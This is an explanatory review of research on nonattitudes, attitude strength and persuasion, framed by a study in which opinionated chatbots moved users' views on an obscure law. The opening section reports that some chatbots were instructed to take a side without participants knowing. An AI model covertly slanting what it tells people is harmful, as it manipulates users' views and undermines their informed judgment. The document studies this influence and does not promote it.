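# Opinions on unfamiliar issues and their susceptibility to AI persuasion

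## What it means to have no opinion, and how a shift is measured

The Lacey Act of 1900 is a United States conservation law that bans trade in illegally obtained wildlife, fish and plants. Few Americans have heard of it. Suppose a survey asks one of them how far she agrees with a statement about the Act, and she ticks "I Don't Know Enough to Say". She then asks a chatbot "What is the Lacey Act?", reads a few short replies, and asks about the pros and cons. When the survey question comes up again, she moderately agrees. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) put people through this sequence in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. About four in five opening messages were a "What is...?" question. The participants did not know that some of the chatbots had instructions to take a side.

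A language model, the kind of program that runs such a chatbot, generates text in response to text. An opinionated language model favours one side of an issue because of its instructions or its training. People who converse with such a model, or who write while it suggests how to continue (co-writing), tend to state views closer to the model's side afterwards. It is less clear whether the shift is larger among people who, like the woman above, had no opinion to begin with. Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals four times a year, and a voter who first asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar proposal gets the explanation and any slant in the same reply. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about those votes, describes a model in this role as "an unelected participant" in Swiss democracy.

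### Attitudes, and answers without one

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, favourable or unfavourable, that exists before anyone asks about it. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone represented attitudes as positions on a line from most strongly in favour to most strongly against, with a neutral zone for the indifferent somewhere in between. Most opinion questions still rely on this model, which has no position for people who have no attitude at all.

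A stated view is the answer a person gives when asked, whether or not it reflects an attitude. An answer that reflects no attitude is a nonattitude, a term the political scientist Philip Converse introduced to explain why many Americans' survey answers fluctuated from one interview to the next. It is not fully settled how empty an answer must be to count as one. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate, Smith (1981) found that Converse's own descriptions ranged from "meaningless opinions that vary randomly" to "very ad hoc feelings". The term clearly covers people who have no idea what the question refers to, and people who understand it but feel nothing about the issue. On Smith's reading, it apparently also covers people who had no feeling about the issue until the interviewer raised it, but who understood the question and gave a sincere answer on the spot. Smith concluded that attitudes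 and nonattitudes lie on a continuum.

That last group is important for persuasion. Someone who has never heard of the Lacey Act may have detested poaching all her life, and once she learns what the law does, she can form a view based on that conviction. Someone who guesses has no such conviction to draw on, though both people would have ticked "don't know" the day before.

A prior is the view a person holds before receiving a message, together with their confidence in it. Two people can both rate a policy at 70 out of 100, one after years of thought and the other after very little, but only the second has a weak prior. Attitude strength is the extent to which an attitude lasts, resists change and guides behaviour. The review *Attitude Strength* (2023) defines it more briefly as what makes attitudes "durable and impactful". If strength includes resistance to change, the claim that strong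 attitudes resist persuasion is true by definition and no experiment can test it. Researchers therefore first measure something else, such as how certain people feel, how important they find the issue, how much they know about it or how quickly an answer comes to mind, and then check whether it predicts resistance. They can measure these indicators in two ways, for example by asking people how much they know or by counting the facts they can list, and the results do not always agree.

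Issue familiarity is how much a person has heard or knows about an issue, which is different from how strongly the person feels about it. A customs lawyer may know every clause of the Lacey Act and not care whether Congress repeals it. Someone who hates poaching may never have heard of the act, but strongly oppose repeal on learning that it bans trade in poached wildlife. Studies that choose an obscure topic to find people with weak attitudes are using familiarity as a proxy for attitude strength. This is often reasonable, but it would misclassify both of these people.

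### Never heard of it, don't care, can't decide

People may say they have "no opinion" for at least three reasons. They may never have heard of the issue, they may know of it but not care, or they may care and be torn. For example, someone may want endangered timber protected but also think the paperwork overburdens small instrument makers. Psychologists call being torn ambivalence, which is different from neutrality. According to *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, a study of attitudes to robots, people who are highly ambivalent about something take longer to evaluate it, report unpleasant feelings and show bodily arousal.

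Survey interviewers can be trained to distinguish people who have no opinion from people whose opinion is mixed. *Characteristics of Nonopinion and No Opinion Response Groups* (1978) reports a survey of 1,551 people across the United States about wind energy, in which trained interviewers sorted evasive replies into these two kinds. The researchers then compared the groups on education, awareness of the topic, knowledge, media exposure and features of where they lived. People with no opinion and people with a mixed one differed from each other and from those who took a side.

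Most questionnaires lose the difference, because they offer a single line from "against" to "for" and everyone without a side lands in the middle. The midpoint, as *Beyond the bipolar* puts the problem in a discussion of satisfaction scales, often fails to separate ambivalence from indifference, and some people who choose it report mixed feelings when asked. The usual remedy is to ask two questions, one about how positive the thing is, ignoring its bad sides, and one about how negative it is, ignoring its good sides. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database*, which describes a picture collection built for studying complex attitudes, gives the most common way of combining the two ratings, P for positive and N for negative:

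$$\text{ambivalence} = \frac{P + N}{2} - |P - N|$$

The first term measures how intense the reactions are, and the second measures how lopsided they are. On scales from 1 to 7, the man who is torn about the Lacey Act might answer 6 and 6 and score 6. A convinced supporter who answers 6 and 1 scores −1.5, and an indifferent person who answers 1 and 1 scores 1.

The formula cannot distinguish someone who knows of the law but does not care about it from someone who has never heard of it, since both will give two low ratings. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask about familiarity directly. Fisher and colleagues did so, with answers ranging from "Never Heard of This" to "Very Knowledgeable", and asked about agreement separately.

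### The logic of a persuasion experiment

To test whether a message persuades, researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets the message or a control group that does not, then compare the groups' average stated views afterwards. The difference between those averages is the persuasive effect. Because assignment is random, age, party, temperament and prior views differ between the groups only by chance, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message. Many studies also ask the question beforehand. Suppose the group that talks to an opinionated chatbot goes from 50 to 62 on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), and the control group goes from 50 to 55. The effect is 7 points rather than 12, because the control group also rose by 5.

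Measuring persuasion requires a control group on any issue, but especially on unfamiliar ones, because people without an opinion can change their answers even when nothing has persuaded them. Suppose people pick numbers between 0 and 100 at random. Those who first pick below 30 average about 15. When asked again, they average about 50, a shift of 35 points towards support without any message. Control participants who also started below 30 shift by about the same amount, so subtracting their shift from the treatment group's removes this effect.

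The measured shift also depends on what the control group does. If its members do nothing, or chat about an unrelated topic, they still know nothing about the Lacey Act when they are asked again, so the measured effect combines learning what the law is with hearing an advocate describe it. If they discuss the same law with a neutral chatbot, the comparison isolates the effect of the slant, provided that the neutral chatbot does not itself shift opinions in one direction. Fisher and colleagues used such a control and found that it also changed people's opinions. On subjects that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position, and the liberal chatbot had no measurable effect beyond that. Two experiments on equally obscure issues can therefore find very different effects because one control group learns nothing about the issue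 and the other hears a neutral account of it.

Researchers report effects in points on the answer scale or in standard deviations. Points are easy to picture, but a point on a 0 to 100 scale is not the same as a step on a seven-answer scale, so researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. In planning their experiment, Fisher and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 1.8 steps on a six-answer scale, so a difference of one step would be about 0.56 standard deviations.

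Converting shifts to standard deviations can distort comparisons between obscure and famous issues. On an issue few people know, answers may cluster around the middle, with a standard deviation of, say, 15 points. On an issue that divides the public, it might be 35. A shift of 5 points is then 0.33 standard deviations on the obscure issue and 0.14 on the divisive one, and a reader who saw only the standardised figures would conclude that people without firm views are more than twice as easy to move. The limits of the scale can create a similar false impression. A person at 50 can move 50 points in either direction, while a committed supporter at 95 can rise by only 5, however good the argument.

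Randomly assigning people to a chatbot does not by itself show whether weak priors enlarge its effect. Weak priors would be a moderator, a characteristic of people or issues with which the size of an effect varies, and experimenters do not usually randomly assign how much participants know about an issue. People who have never heard of an issue also differ from those who have in education, interest in politics and much else, and any of these could be what makes them easier or harder to persuade. Fisher and colleagues caution that their own comparison of participants who knew more and less about AI is a correlation, and that a causal reading would need more evidence.

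Pretreatment, which is exposure to arguments before the experiment begins, makes comparisons between issues, rather than between people, harder to interpret. A person who has heard the case for gun control many times may barely move on hearing it again, either because her attitude is strong or because the argument already changed it years ago. The measured effect would be small in both cases.

### Forming a view and changing one

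Someone who moves from "I don't know" to "moderately agree" has formed a view, while someone who moves from 30 to 45 on a numerical scale has changed a view, or at least softened it. Changing a view means giving something up and perhaps admitting an error, but forming one may require only a clear explanation of the issue. An opinionated chatbot that gives a person their first account of an issue is therefore doing something different from one that argues against an existing conviction, even if both shift opinion by 10 points.

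The scales used in experiments tend to blur the difference between having no opinion and holding a moderate one. In the Lacey Act experiment, "I Don't Know Enough to Say" counted as 0, halfway between disagreement and agreement, and the researchers removed that option after the conversation. Everyone who had chosen it therefore had to move at least one step, whether or not they were persuaded. The comparison between groups remains fair because the same was true of the control group, but an individual's one-step change may reflect only the removal of the option. Scoring ignorance as 0 also treats it as a moderate position that the person held and then abandoned.

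Experiments that never offer a "don't know" option have the opposite problem, because they can count people who are forming a view as people who are changing one. Many people may lack a view even on a question as familiar as how conservative or liberal they are. Smith reports an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, in which 4.7 per cent said they did not know when the question left the option out and 22.4 per cent said so when it was included. The share would probably be higher for a question about an obscure law.

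### What the evidence has to decide

People may be easier to persuade when their prior beliefs are weak. Someone who has never thought about the Lacey Act has no position to defend and no counterarguments ready, so they would put up little resistance to what a chatbot writes. This resembles the traditional assumption in attitude research that virtually every persuasion technique works better on weak attitudes than on strong ones.

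Weak priors may make little difference to how far people shift. People who do not care about an issue may resist less, but they may also skim the chatbot's replies. People with firm views may meet facts that are new to them and shift by about as much as anyone else. *Attitude Strength* points to recent research in which some techniques seem to work better on strong attitudes, which qualifies the traditional assumption that such attitudes are harder to change.

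A third view is that people with weak priors can show large shifts without forming an attitude. The woman who now moderately agrees may be reporting what she has just read, as one can summarise a leaflet without being persuaded by it, and if asked again in a month she might answer "I don't know" once more. In that case, her answer expressed a nonattitude both before and after the conversation, but the second answer reflected the chatbot's slant. Her answer could be easy to move whether or not she formed an attitude, so a large effect measured minutes after the conversation cannot show whether she did. Finding out requires a later interview, a counterargument or an actual decision.

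## Survey evidence that people state opinions they do not hold

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, University of Michigan interviewers put the same policy questions to the same sample of Americans. One statement was that the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". Left and right had long disagreed about this, and little happened in those four years that would have changed the mind of anyone who followed the dispute. Yet people's answers to it changed more between interviews than their answers to any other policy question in the set. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, concluded that most of the public had no real view on the matter.

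### Too many changed answers

On a typical question in the panel, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept to their side, although he inferred this from how well their answers matched their votes rather than from repeated interviews. Ordinary Americans were much more consistent about which party they supported. They were also more consistent about school desegregation than about foreign aid, which Converse attributed to most people having feelings about a visible group of fellow citizens but finding the workings of foreign policy remote.

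Two findings suggest that real changes of mind don't explain most of the changed answers. The overall division of opinion hardly moved, as Smith notes, so converts in one direction would have had to cancel out converts in the other almost exactly. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did, whereas the more recent answers should have been a better guide if views had drifted over time.

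Converse could find only two mixtures of people that would produce this pattern. In one, some people deliberately switched sides at every interview, which required them to remember their previous answer for two years. He dismissed this as nonsense. In the other, a hard core held a perfectly stable opinion and everyone else answered at random. He called this a "black and white" model because it leaves out people who move from one real opinion to another.

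### The model in numbers

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 hold fixed views, ten on each side of an issue, and the other 80 choose a side by coin toss at every interview. Between any two interviews, about half of those 80 change their answer, so about 40 per cent of the group switches sides although nobody has changed their mind.

A correlation measures how well one answer predicts another, and here it runs from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (perfect prediction). Score support as +1 and opposition as −1. Because the two sides are equally large, the correlation is the average of each person's first score multiplied by their second. For people with fixed views that product is always 1. For coin-tossers it is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages 0. The whole population therefore gives

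$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$$

This holds for 1956 and 1958, for 1958 and 1960, and for 1956 and 1960, since a coin has no memory.

Suppose instead that every answer is sincere and views change gradually, with neighbouring interviews again correlating at 0.2. A person's 1956 view then affects their 1960 answer only through their 1958 view, so the first and third interviews correlate at 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.

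Converse also tested the model in a more demanding way. If it is right, everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must be a coin-tosser, and their 1958 answers should be no guide to their 1960 answers. The people who stayed put are a mixture. In the imaginary population they number 60, of whom 20 hold fixed views and 40 are coin-tossers who happened to land on the same side twice, so their correlation should be 20/60, or 0.33. For the real answers on power and housing, where the overall correlation was 0.24, Converse predicted 0 among the switchers and 0.47 among the rest. He found 0.004 and 0.49. (His figures come from a scale with more than two answers, so they do not line up exactly with the imaginary ones.)

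The other policy questions fitted less well. A pair of results might be 0.07 and 0.35, which Converse attributed to a small "third force" of people who really had changed their minds. He estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion about power and housing, and that people with real opinions did not form a clear majority on any of the eight issues he examined. They were often different people on different issues, so someone who cared about civil rights might have no opinion on foreign aid.

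### Achen's reply: blame the question

The statement about power and housing is a poor question because it combines two issues. Someone might want the government to run power stations but not build houses. That person could sincerely agree one year and disagree two years later, depending on which half of the sentence they focused on. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that nearly all the inconsistency in the panel came from vague questions rather than from the respondents.

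In this reading each person has a stable position, and each answer is that position plus a random error. Let V be the variance of people's true positions, which is a measure of how far apart they are, and E the variance of the errors. The correlation between any two interviews is then

$$\frac{V}{V + E}$$

If E is four times V, this comes to 1/5, or 0.2. The true positions never move, so the correlation between the first and third interviews is also 0.2. The coin-tossers produced exactly the same correlations, which is why the argument could go on for decades over the same data. Two interviews would have been even less useful because, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out, it is impossible to tell systematic change from random fluctuation with only two.

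Converse's test on people who switched sides is strong evidence against gradual change, but it does not rule out Achen's reading. In a second imaginary population, nobody tosses a coin. Half lean towards support and half towards opposition, but the question is worded so vaguely that everyone states their own leaning only about 72 per cent of the time. Again 40 per cent switch between any two interviews. Someone who leans towards support is just as likely to switch from "agree" to "disagree" as the other way round, so a switcher's second answer gives no clue to their leaning. The correlation between the second and third answers is therefore 0 among switchers and 0.33 among those who stayed put, as before.

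| Imaginary population | Switch between neighbouring interviews | Correlation, first and third interviews | Same side three times | Same side four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fixed, 80% tossing a coin | 40% | 0.2 | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone has a stable leaning, stated 72% of the time | 40% | 0.2 | 40% | 28% |
| Everyone sincere, views drifting | 40% | 0.04 | 36% | 22% |

It takes a fourth interview to distinguish people who answer at random from people with stable leanings, and even then the difference is only two percentage points, which a sample of a thousand could easily miss. Hill and Kriesi later fitted statistical models to panels with four interviews. According to Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Hill and Kriesi's results were more consistent with Converse's account than with measurement error.

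If the wording of a question makes people's answers unstable, it should affect everyone about equally. Achen found that the size of the error varied only slightly with respondents' characteristics. He also pointed out that Converse had reworded the questions for members of Congress because they found the simple versions hard to answer, which weakens the contrast between politicians and the public. But Converse found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave far steadier answers to the standard question about it, with stability approaching that of party loyalty. This difference is hard to explain by wording alone, because everyone was asked the same question.

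### Averaging answers, and knowing who stands where

If vague wording causes errors in survey answers, averaging the answers to several questions about the same area lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) used this method in *The Strength of Issues* and argued that stable opinions are widespread after all, at least on broad areas of policy.

Freeder and colleagues object that averaging reduces random noise from any source. The imaginary populations show how this can mislead. In Achen's formula, averaging four questions instead of using one cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5. The correlation also rises to 0.5 in the population of coin-tossers, even though 80 of the 100 people still have no view, provided the 20 with fixed views take the same side on all four questions. Four tosses seldom all agree,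 so the coin-tossers' averages bunch around the middle and have less effect on the correlation. In an American panel from 1972 and 1976, averaging four economic questions raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.61, which either account could explain.

Earlier researchers had mostly compared people who knew a lot about politics in general with people who knew little, and had often found small differences. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation was 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable. Freeder and colleagues instead compared people by whether they knew where the candidates or parties stood on the particular issue. The surveys they used had asked respondents to place the candidates or parties on the same scale as themselves, and they counted respondents as knowing if they put the more left-wing one to the left in both interviews.

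The differences were now large. Among people who placed the 1972 and 1976 presidential candidates correctly on all four economic questions, answers correlated at 0.88 across the four years. Among those who placed them correctly on none, the correlation was 0.36, even with averaging. Only 8 per cent of respondents got all four right, so the 0.88 is based on few people, but the averages over the British and American panels with four questions were similar, at 0.82 and 0.34.

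Defenders of Achen can point out that people who know the parties' positions also tend to hold more extreme views, and that a wider spread of true positions raises a correlation even when the errors are just as large. In the formula above, quadrupling V while E stays the same raises the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5. Freeder and colleagues therefore also counted how many steps people moved on a seven-step scale. They compared each person's answers on different issues, so differences between people in age, attentiveness or general interest can't explain the results. People moved 1.22 steps on average, but about a quarter of a step less on issues where they knew the parties' positions, and about half a step less where they also agreed with their own party at the start. These differences are smaller than the correlations suggest, but vague questions alone would not produce them.

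Freeder and colleagues estimate that about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. That is higher than Converse's figure for power and housing, but still a minority. Abortion and busing to desegregate schools were exceptions. Even people who could not say where the parties stood held moderately stable views on these issues.

### Laws that do not exist

Panels reveal nonattitudes only by inference, but surveys can also ask about something on which nobody could have an attitude. Around 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. By Smith's account, 33 per cent took a side. Bishop called the answers "pseudo-opinions". The University of Cincinnati (2019) attributes them to social pressure in polling, in a news item on a *Vanity Fair* article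 that retells the story. According to HuffPost, which repeated the question with the polling company YouGov, 20 to 40 per cent of Americans gave an opinion across a series of such surveys on invented and little-known laws.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample of Americans about real laws so obscure that almost nobody could have known them, and 26 to 31 per cent offered opinions. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public also gave opinions on policy issues that did not exist.

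A third is much less than the four-fifths whom Converse thought had no real opinion about power and housing. But respondents who see an unfamiliar name like "the Public Affairs Act of 1975" can tell that they may not know the issue. The statement about power and housing uses only familiar words, so it is easier to answer without having thought about it.

Few respondents seem to have answered at random, though some apparently did. Smith reports that many of Schuman and Presser's respondents favoured curbing inflation and supported the Monetary Control Act because they guessed wrongly from its name that it was meant to do so. The act dealt with bank regulation. Others relied on a general feeling about the government or the economy. Few seem to have mistaken the law for another they had heard of. When HuffPost and YouGov repeated Bishop's question, the answers divided along party lines, which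 would not happen if people were answering at random.

These answers are nonattitudes towards the act, but they draw on real attitudes towards something else. They should therefore correlate with a person's other opinions and, as Smith expects, be somewhat consistent over time. Researchers running a panel study could easily mistake such a guess for a settled view, because the same name would prompt the same guess two years later.

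### What "don't know" catches

Many people will admit to having no opinion if the question makes it easy. Schuman and Presser found that explicitly offering "don't know" typically raised the share who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. Sturgis and Smith report that in both American research programmes, asking first whether people had an opinion cut the share who took a side on invented or obscure laws from a third to around one in ten.

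Some people who lack an opinion will still say they have one, even when they are asked that first. The Michigan interviewers told people that they need not have an opinion on every issue, and asked whether they had one before asking what it was. The answers that looked random to Converse came from people who had said they had an opinion.

Testing what people know is also not enough to identify opinions they do not hold. In one local survey that Smith reviews, between 14 and 47 per cent of those who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. In a Gallup poll, 96 per cent gave an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget, but a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time and another 8 per cent wrongly thought it was. Some of these opinions may have been real. As Smith points out, a free-market conservative can oppose raising the minimum wage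 without knowing how much it is, because he objects to having one.

Some people who answer "don't know" do have an attitude. In the 1978 survey on wind energy, interviewers classed 45 per cent of the "don't knows" as ambivalent. In the Michigan surveys of 1956 and 1960, the answer card included "not sure, it depends", and interviewers recorded "no opinion" separately. Smith calculated that 34 per cent of the answers that took no side in 1956 were ambivalent, and 41 per cent in 1960. Others may have wanted to keep their opinion private or finish the interview quickly. A researcher who uses "don't know" to identify people without a prior will therefore include many ambivalent people, and will also miss many people who guess at an answer.

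### Unstable answers and persuasion

None of these surveys gave a persuasive message to a random half of the sample, so they did not measure a persuasive effect and cannot show whether coin-tossers are easy to persuade. Suppose the 100 imaginary people all receive a leaflet in favour of private power and housing. If the 80 coin-tossers ignore it and toss again, about 20 move towards support and about 20 away from it, so the leaflet has no effect. If all 80 adopt the leaflet's position, support rises from 50 per cent to 90. A correlation of 0.2 between answers given before the leaflet arrives is compatible with both outcomes.

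If Achen was right about the panel, the unstable answers came from people whose positions had not moved in four years, and there is no reason to expect a leaflet to move them easily. People who are torn may be easier to move. Converse considered whether his random answers might come from people who cared about the issue but were exactly balanced between the two sides, so that a slight change in wording would tip them one way. He found this absurd for power and housing, because it meant that everyone was either completely certain or perfectly undecided. Zaller and Feldman gave mixed feelings a much larger role, arguing that people answer from whichever considerations come to mind.

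Experiments on question wording are the closest these surveys come to a test. Researchers had long assumed that changing the wording or order of questions would have more effect on people with weak attitudes. According to Smith, Schuman and Presser found that more often than not the effects were no larger among less educated or less politically interested people. Where the effects did differ, they were usually larger in these groups, as expected. In particular, adding an explicit counterargument to a question tended to influence less educated people more. Smith warned against reading much into this, because less educated people may have weaker attitudes, or they may have equally firm attitudes but be less practised at defending them.

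Someone who guesses what a law does from its name can change their opinion of it greatly without being persuaded in the usual sense. A supporter of the Monetary Control Act who is told that it regulates banks may drop her support at once, even though her view of inflation has not changed. A false description would have the same effect if she believed it.

People who give stable answers may also be open to persuasion. Achen cites W. Lance Bennett's argument that uninformed citizens may develop stable opinions because they know so little, which leaves them open to symbolic appeals from political leaders. Freeder and colleagues acknowledge that many people with stable views may have taken them from their party. They chose panels from periods when the parties' positions stayed roughly constant, so voters who would have changed their views with their party look as stable in the data as voters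 who would not have.

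## Theories of how opinions form and what they predict about persuasion

Converse and Achen disagreed about why survey answers change when nobody has tried to change them. Predicting what a persuasive message will do requires a theory of how people arrive at their answers. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) start from "considerations", their term for reasons to favour one side of an issue. They describe a teacher who told an interviewer in May 1987 that the government should spend more because of a crisis in education. A month later the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. On their account, the teacher could have held both considerations all along and thought of a different one at each interview.

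Many people seem to hold mixed considerations about an issue. When interviewers in the same study made people stop and think before answering, roughly three-quarters showed some conflict about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. If opinions usually work this way, a persuasive message adds to a mix of considerations and seldom replaces a single fixed view.

### Receiving, accepting and sampling

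John Zaller developed this idea into a theory of persuasion in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Masaryk University's *John Zaller's RAS Model* summarises his receive-accept-sample model as a short list of axioms. In the model, a message affects a stated view in three steps. People must first receive the message, meaning they come across it and understand it, which is more likely if they are mentally engaged with the issue. They then accept or resist it. They tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions (their lasting values and loyalties), but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. A message they accept becomes a consideration. Finally, when asked for their opinion, they average the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

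Paying attention to politics makes people more likely to receive a message and less likely to accept one that conflicts with their values. Suppose such a message reaches 20 per cent of people who ignore politics and 80 per cent of those accept it, so it persuades 16 per cent of the group. Among moderately attentive people, 60 per cent receive it and half of those accept it, so it persuades 30 per cent. Among people who follow politics closely, 95 per cent receive it but only a tenth of those accept it, so it persuades 9.5 per cent. Moderately attentive people are persuaded most often because they are more likely to receive the message than people who ignore politics, and less likely to know enough to resist it than people who follow politics closely.

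Which group moves most depends on how likely people are to receive a message and to accept it. A presidential campaign reaches even people who ignore politics, and they become the easiest to influence. When there is no partisan reason to resist, the most attentive people move furthest, because they accept nearly everything they receive. Wikisum's *Zaller*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, gives the early stages of a primary campaign and of the Vietnam War as examples. An obscure law is probably similar, since few people know which side their party is on. In everyday life, then, an argument about the Lacey Act would mostly move people who follow politics, because hardly anyone else would come across it. An experiment removes much of this difference by showing every participant the argument.

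The size of a person's stock of considerations matters at the last step. According to the same notes, the probability of a liberal answer in Zaller's model is

$$\frac{L}{L + C}$$

where L and C are the numbers of liberal and conservative considerations available in the person's mind. Someone with one of each gives a liberal answer half the time, and one new liberal consideration raises this to two-thirds. Someone with ten of each goes only from 50 per cent to 11/21, or 52 per cent. For a person with no considerations the formula gives 0/0, which has no value, and a single accepted message takes the probability straight to 1. In practice the newest consideration may be the only one that a person who rarely thinks about the issue can call to mind.

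People do differ in this way. The least politically aware group in Zaller and Feldman's data made an average of 2.3 relevant remarks about government services, and the most aware made 4.7. But a new consideration can also sway people who must already have had many others. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 per cent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73 per cent when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The extra question contained no argument, but it presumably made people think about equal treatment.

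Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested the model on an issue in the 1988 Canadian election that was both heated and unfamiliar, a technical free-trade agreement with the United States. They found that 65 per cent of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood on relations with the United States, compared with 30 per cent of the least aware third, which fits the model's reception step. But among voters who knew the parties' positions, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion to their values. Among voters whose loyalties or views inclined them against the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 at the bottom of the awareness scale and by 0.55 at the top.

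Among people who had received the messages, the least aware changed their opinions slightly more than the others. Dobrzynska and Blais also criticize the model more generally, because its predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and neither term is precisely defined. A defender of the model can therefore often interpret these terms to fit the result.

### Keeping a running evaluation

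Zaller's model assumes that people store reasons and work out an opinion when they need one. In online processing, which is unrelated to the internet, people update an overall evaluation each time they hear something new, then keep the evaluation and may forget the reasons. *The Responsive Voter* (Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau, 1995) found strong support for online processing in how people judge election candidates.

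If people work this way, their thoughts about an issue need not match their opinion of it, but Zaller and Feldman found that the two matched fairly well. The correlation between people's answers and their remarks averaged 0.70 when the remarks came just after the answers, but was only about 0.40 when they came just before. The later remarks may have matched better because people were justifying their answers, but Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in recording the answers. They also accept that the correlations do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

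People can't have a running evaluation of a law they have never heard of, so the two accounts differ only after the first message arrives. How far each message then moves a person depends on how the running evaluation works. If it is an average of the messages heard, on a scale from 0 to 100, a message at 80 moves someone who has heard one earlier message at 50 to 65, but moves someone who has heard 19 messages averaging 50 only to 51.5. If each message instead adds a fixed amount, both people move equally far.

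The accounts also differ on how long persuasion lasts. On Zaller's account, the woman who learned about the Lacey Act from a chatbot should gradually return to her earlier opinion as the chatbot's arguments become harder to recall. With online processing, she could remain in favour for months without remembering any of the reasons.

### Thinking about the arguments

How long a change lasts is also central to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in 1986. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message. People who are motivated and able to do this take the central route and weigh the arguments against what they already know. Others take the peripheral route and rely on simpler cues, such as whether the source seems expert or how many arguments there are. *Chapter 5 Attitudes, Behavior, and Persuasion*, from an open textbook,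 states that how much people are persuaded and how long the change lasts both vary with the route. Changes that come from careful thought should last longer.

This theory does not give a simple prediction of how far opinions on an unfamiliar issue will move. People who know nothing about wildlife law and do not care about it will probably take the peripheral route, so a fluent and confident reply may move them even if its arguments are poor. If they do think about the arguments, strong ones should move them further, and weak ones should move them less or even in the opposite direction. A person who types her own questions into a chatbot probably thinks more than someone glancing at a leaflet, but she may also just trust the answers.

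Believing that they have thought carefully about an issue can make people more certain of their opinion, whether or not they have. *Attitude Strength* describes an experiment in which students read good arguments for a new university internet policy and then took either an easy or a very hard quiz on them. The experimenters told the students that their score reflected how much they had thought about the message. Students who got the easy quiz were no more favourable to the policy than the others, but they were more certain of their view and more willing to act on it. A long conversation with a chatbot might have a similar effect on people who understood little of it.

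### Why strong attitudes usually resist

Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty's widely accepted 1995 definition of attitude strength includes resistance to change, so the theory has to explain why particular features of an attitude would make it resistant. The usual explanation is that knowledge helps people think of counterarguments and certainty motivates them to do so. People new to an issue have little knowledge or certainty.

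Attitude strength has several components, however, and they can have opposing effects on persuasion. According to *Attitude Strength*, one experiment found that making people more certain increased their resistance when their attitudes were one-sided but made them easier to persuade when they were ambivalent. The review suggests that certainty magnified the effect of ambivalence. A researcher who identified weak attitudes by asking people how certain they felt would have misjudged which ambivalent participants were easier to persuade.

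Whether a message gives one side or both also affects how open people are to it. In a study of gun control, people read a message against their own view. When the message was one-sided, people were less open to it the more their attitude rested on moral conviction. When it also acknowledged a strong argument for their side, the people with the most moral attitudes became the most open. A chatbot asked for pros and cons writes something closer to the two-sided message, so it might lose less influence over committed people than a one-sided leaflet would.

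Many persuasion researchers avoided issues such as abortion because they expected strong attitudes to be hard to change. Their results therefore come disproportionately from issues on which people already had weak attitudes, and those results alone cannot show that persuasion worked because the attitudes were weak.

### Following a party

People can also change their position without considering any argument. Kuipers's *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S* distinguishes voters who find a politician's reasons persuasive from voters who simply adopt the position. When a single survey finds that supporters agree with a politician, they may have adopted the politician's position or backed the politician because they already held it. To tell which, researchers need to interview the same people before and after they learn where the politician stands.

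In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz examined voters' views over time. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, calls the result perhaps the most ironclad evidence so far that presidents and presidential candidates can lead their supporters to new positions on major issues. But these supporters gave the new positions little weight when they voted. According to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), Lenz concluded that American voters choose presidents for their performance, even when the voters disagree with the presidents' policies. Opinions that people take from a party may therefore show up clearly in surveys but affect little else.

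Political parties can still influence people who already have an opinion. When New Zealand held a referendum on changing its flag, the question soon divided the parties. Flags were familiar to everyone, and many people already had a preference. Nicole Satherley and colleagues measured voters' attitudes during the dispute and found that existing opinions moved towards the parties' positions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters' Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*.

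Knowing a lot about politics may make people follow their party more closely. Among well-informed Americans in 2008, 84 per cent of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. Zaller sees no obvious logical link between the two issues and suspects that people took both positions from political leaders, but he accepts that a single survey cannot rule out that they reasoned their way to them independently.

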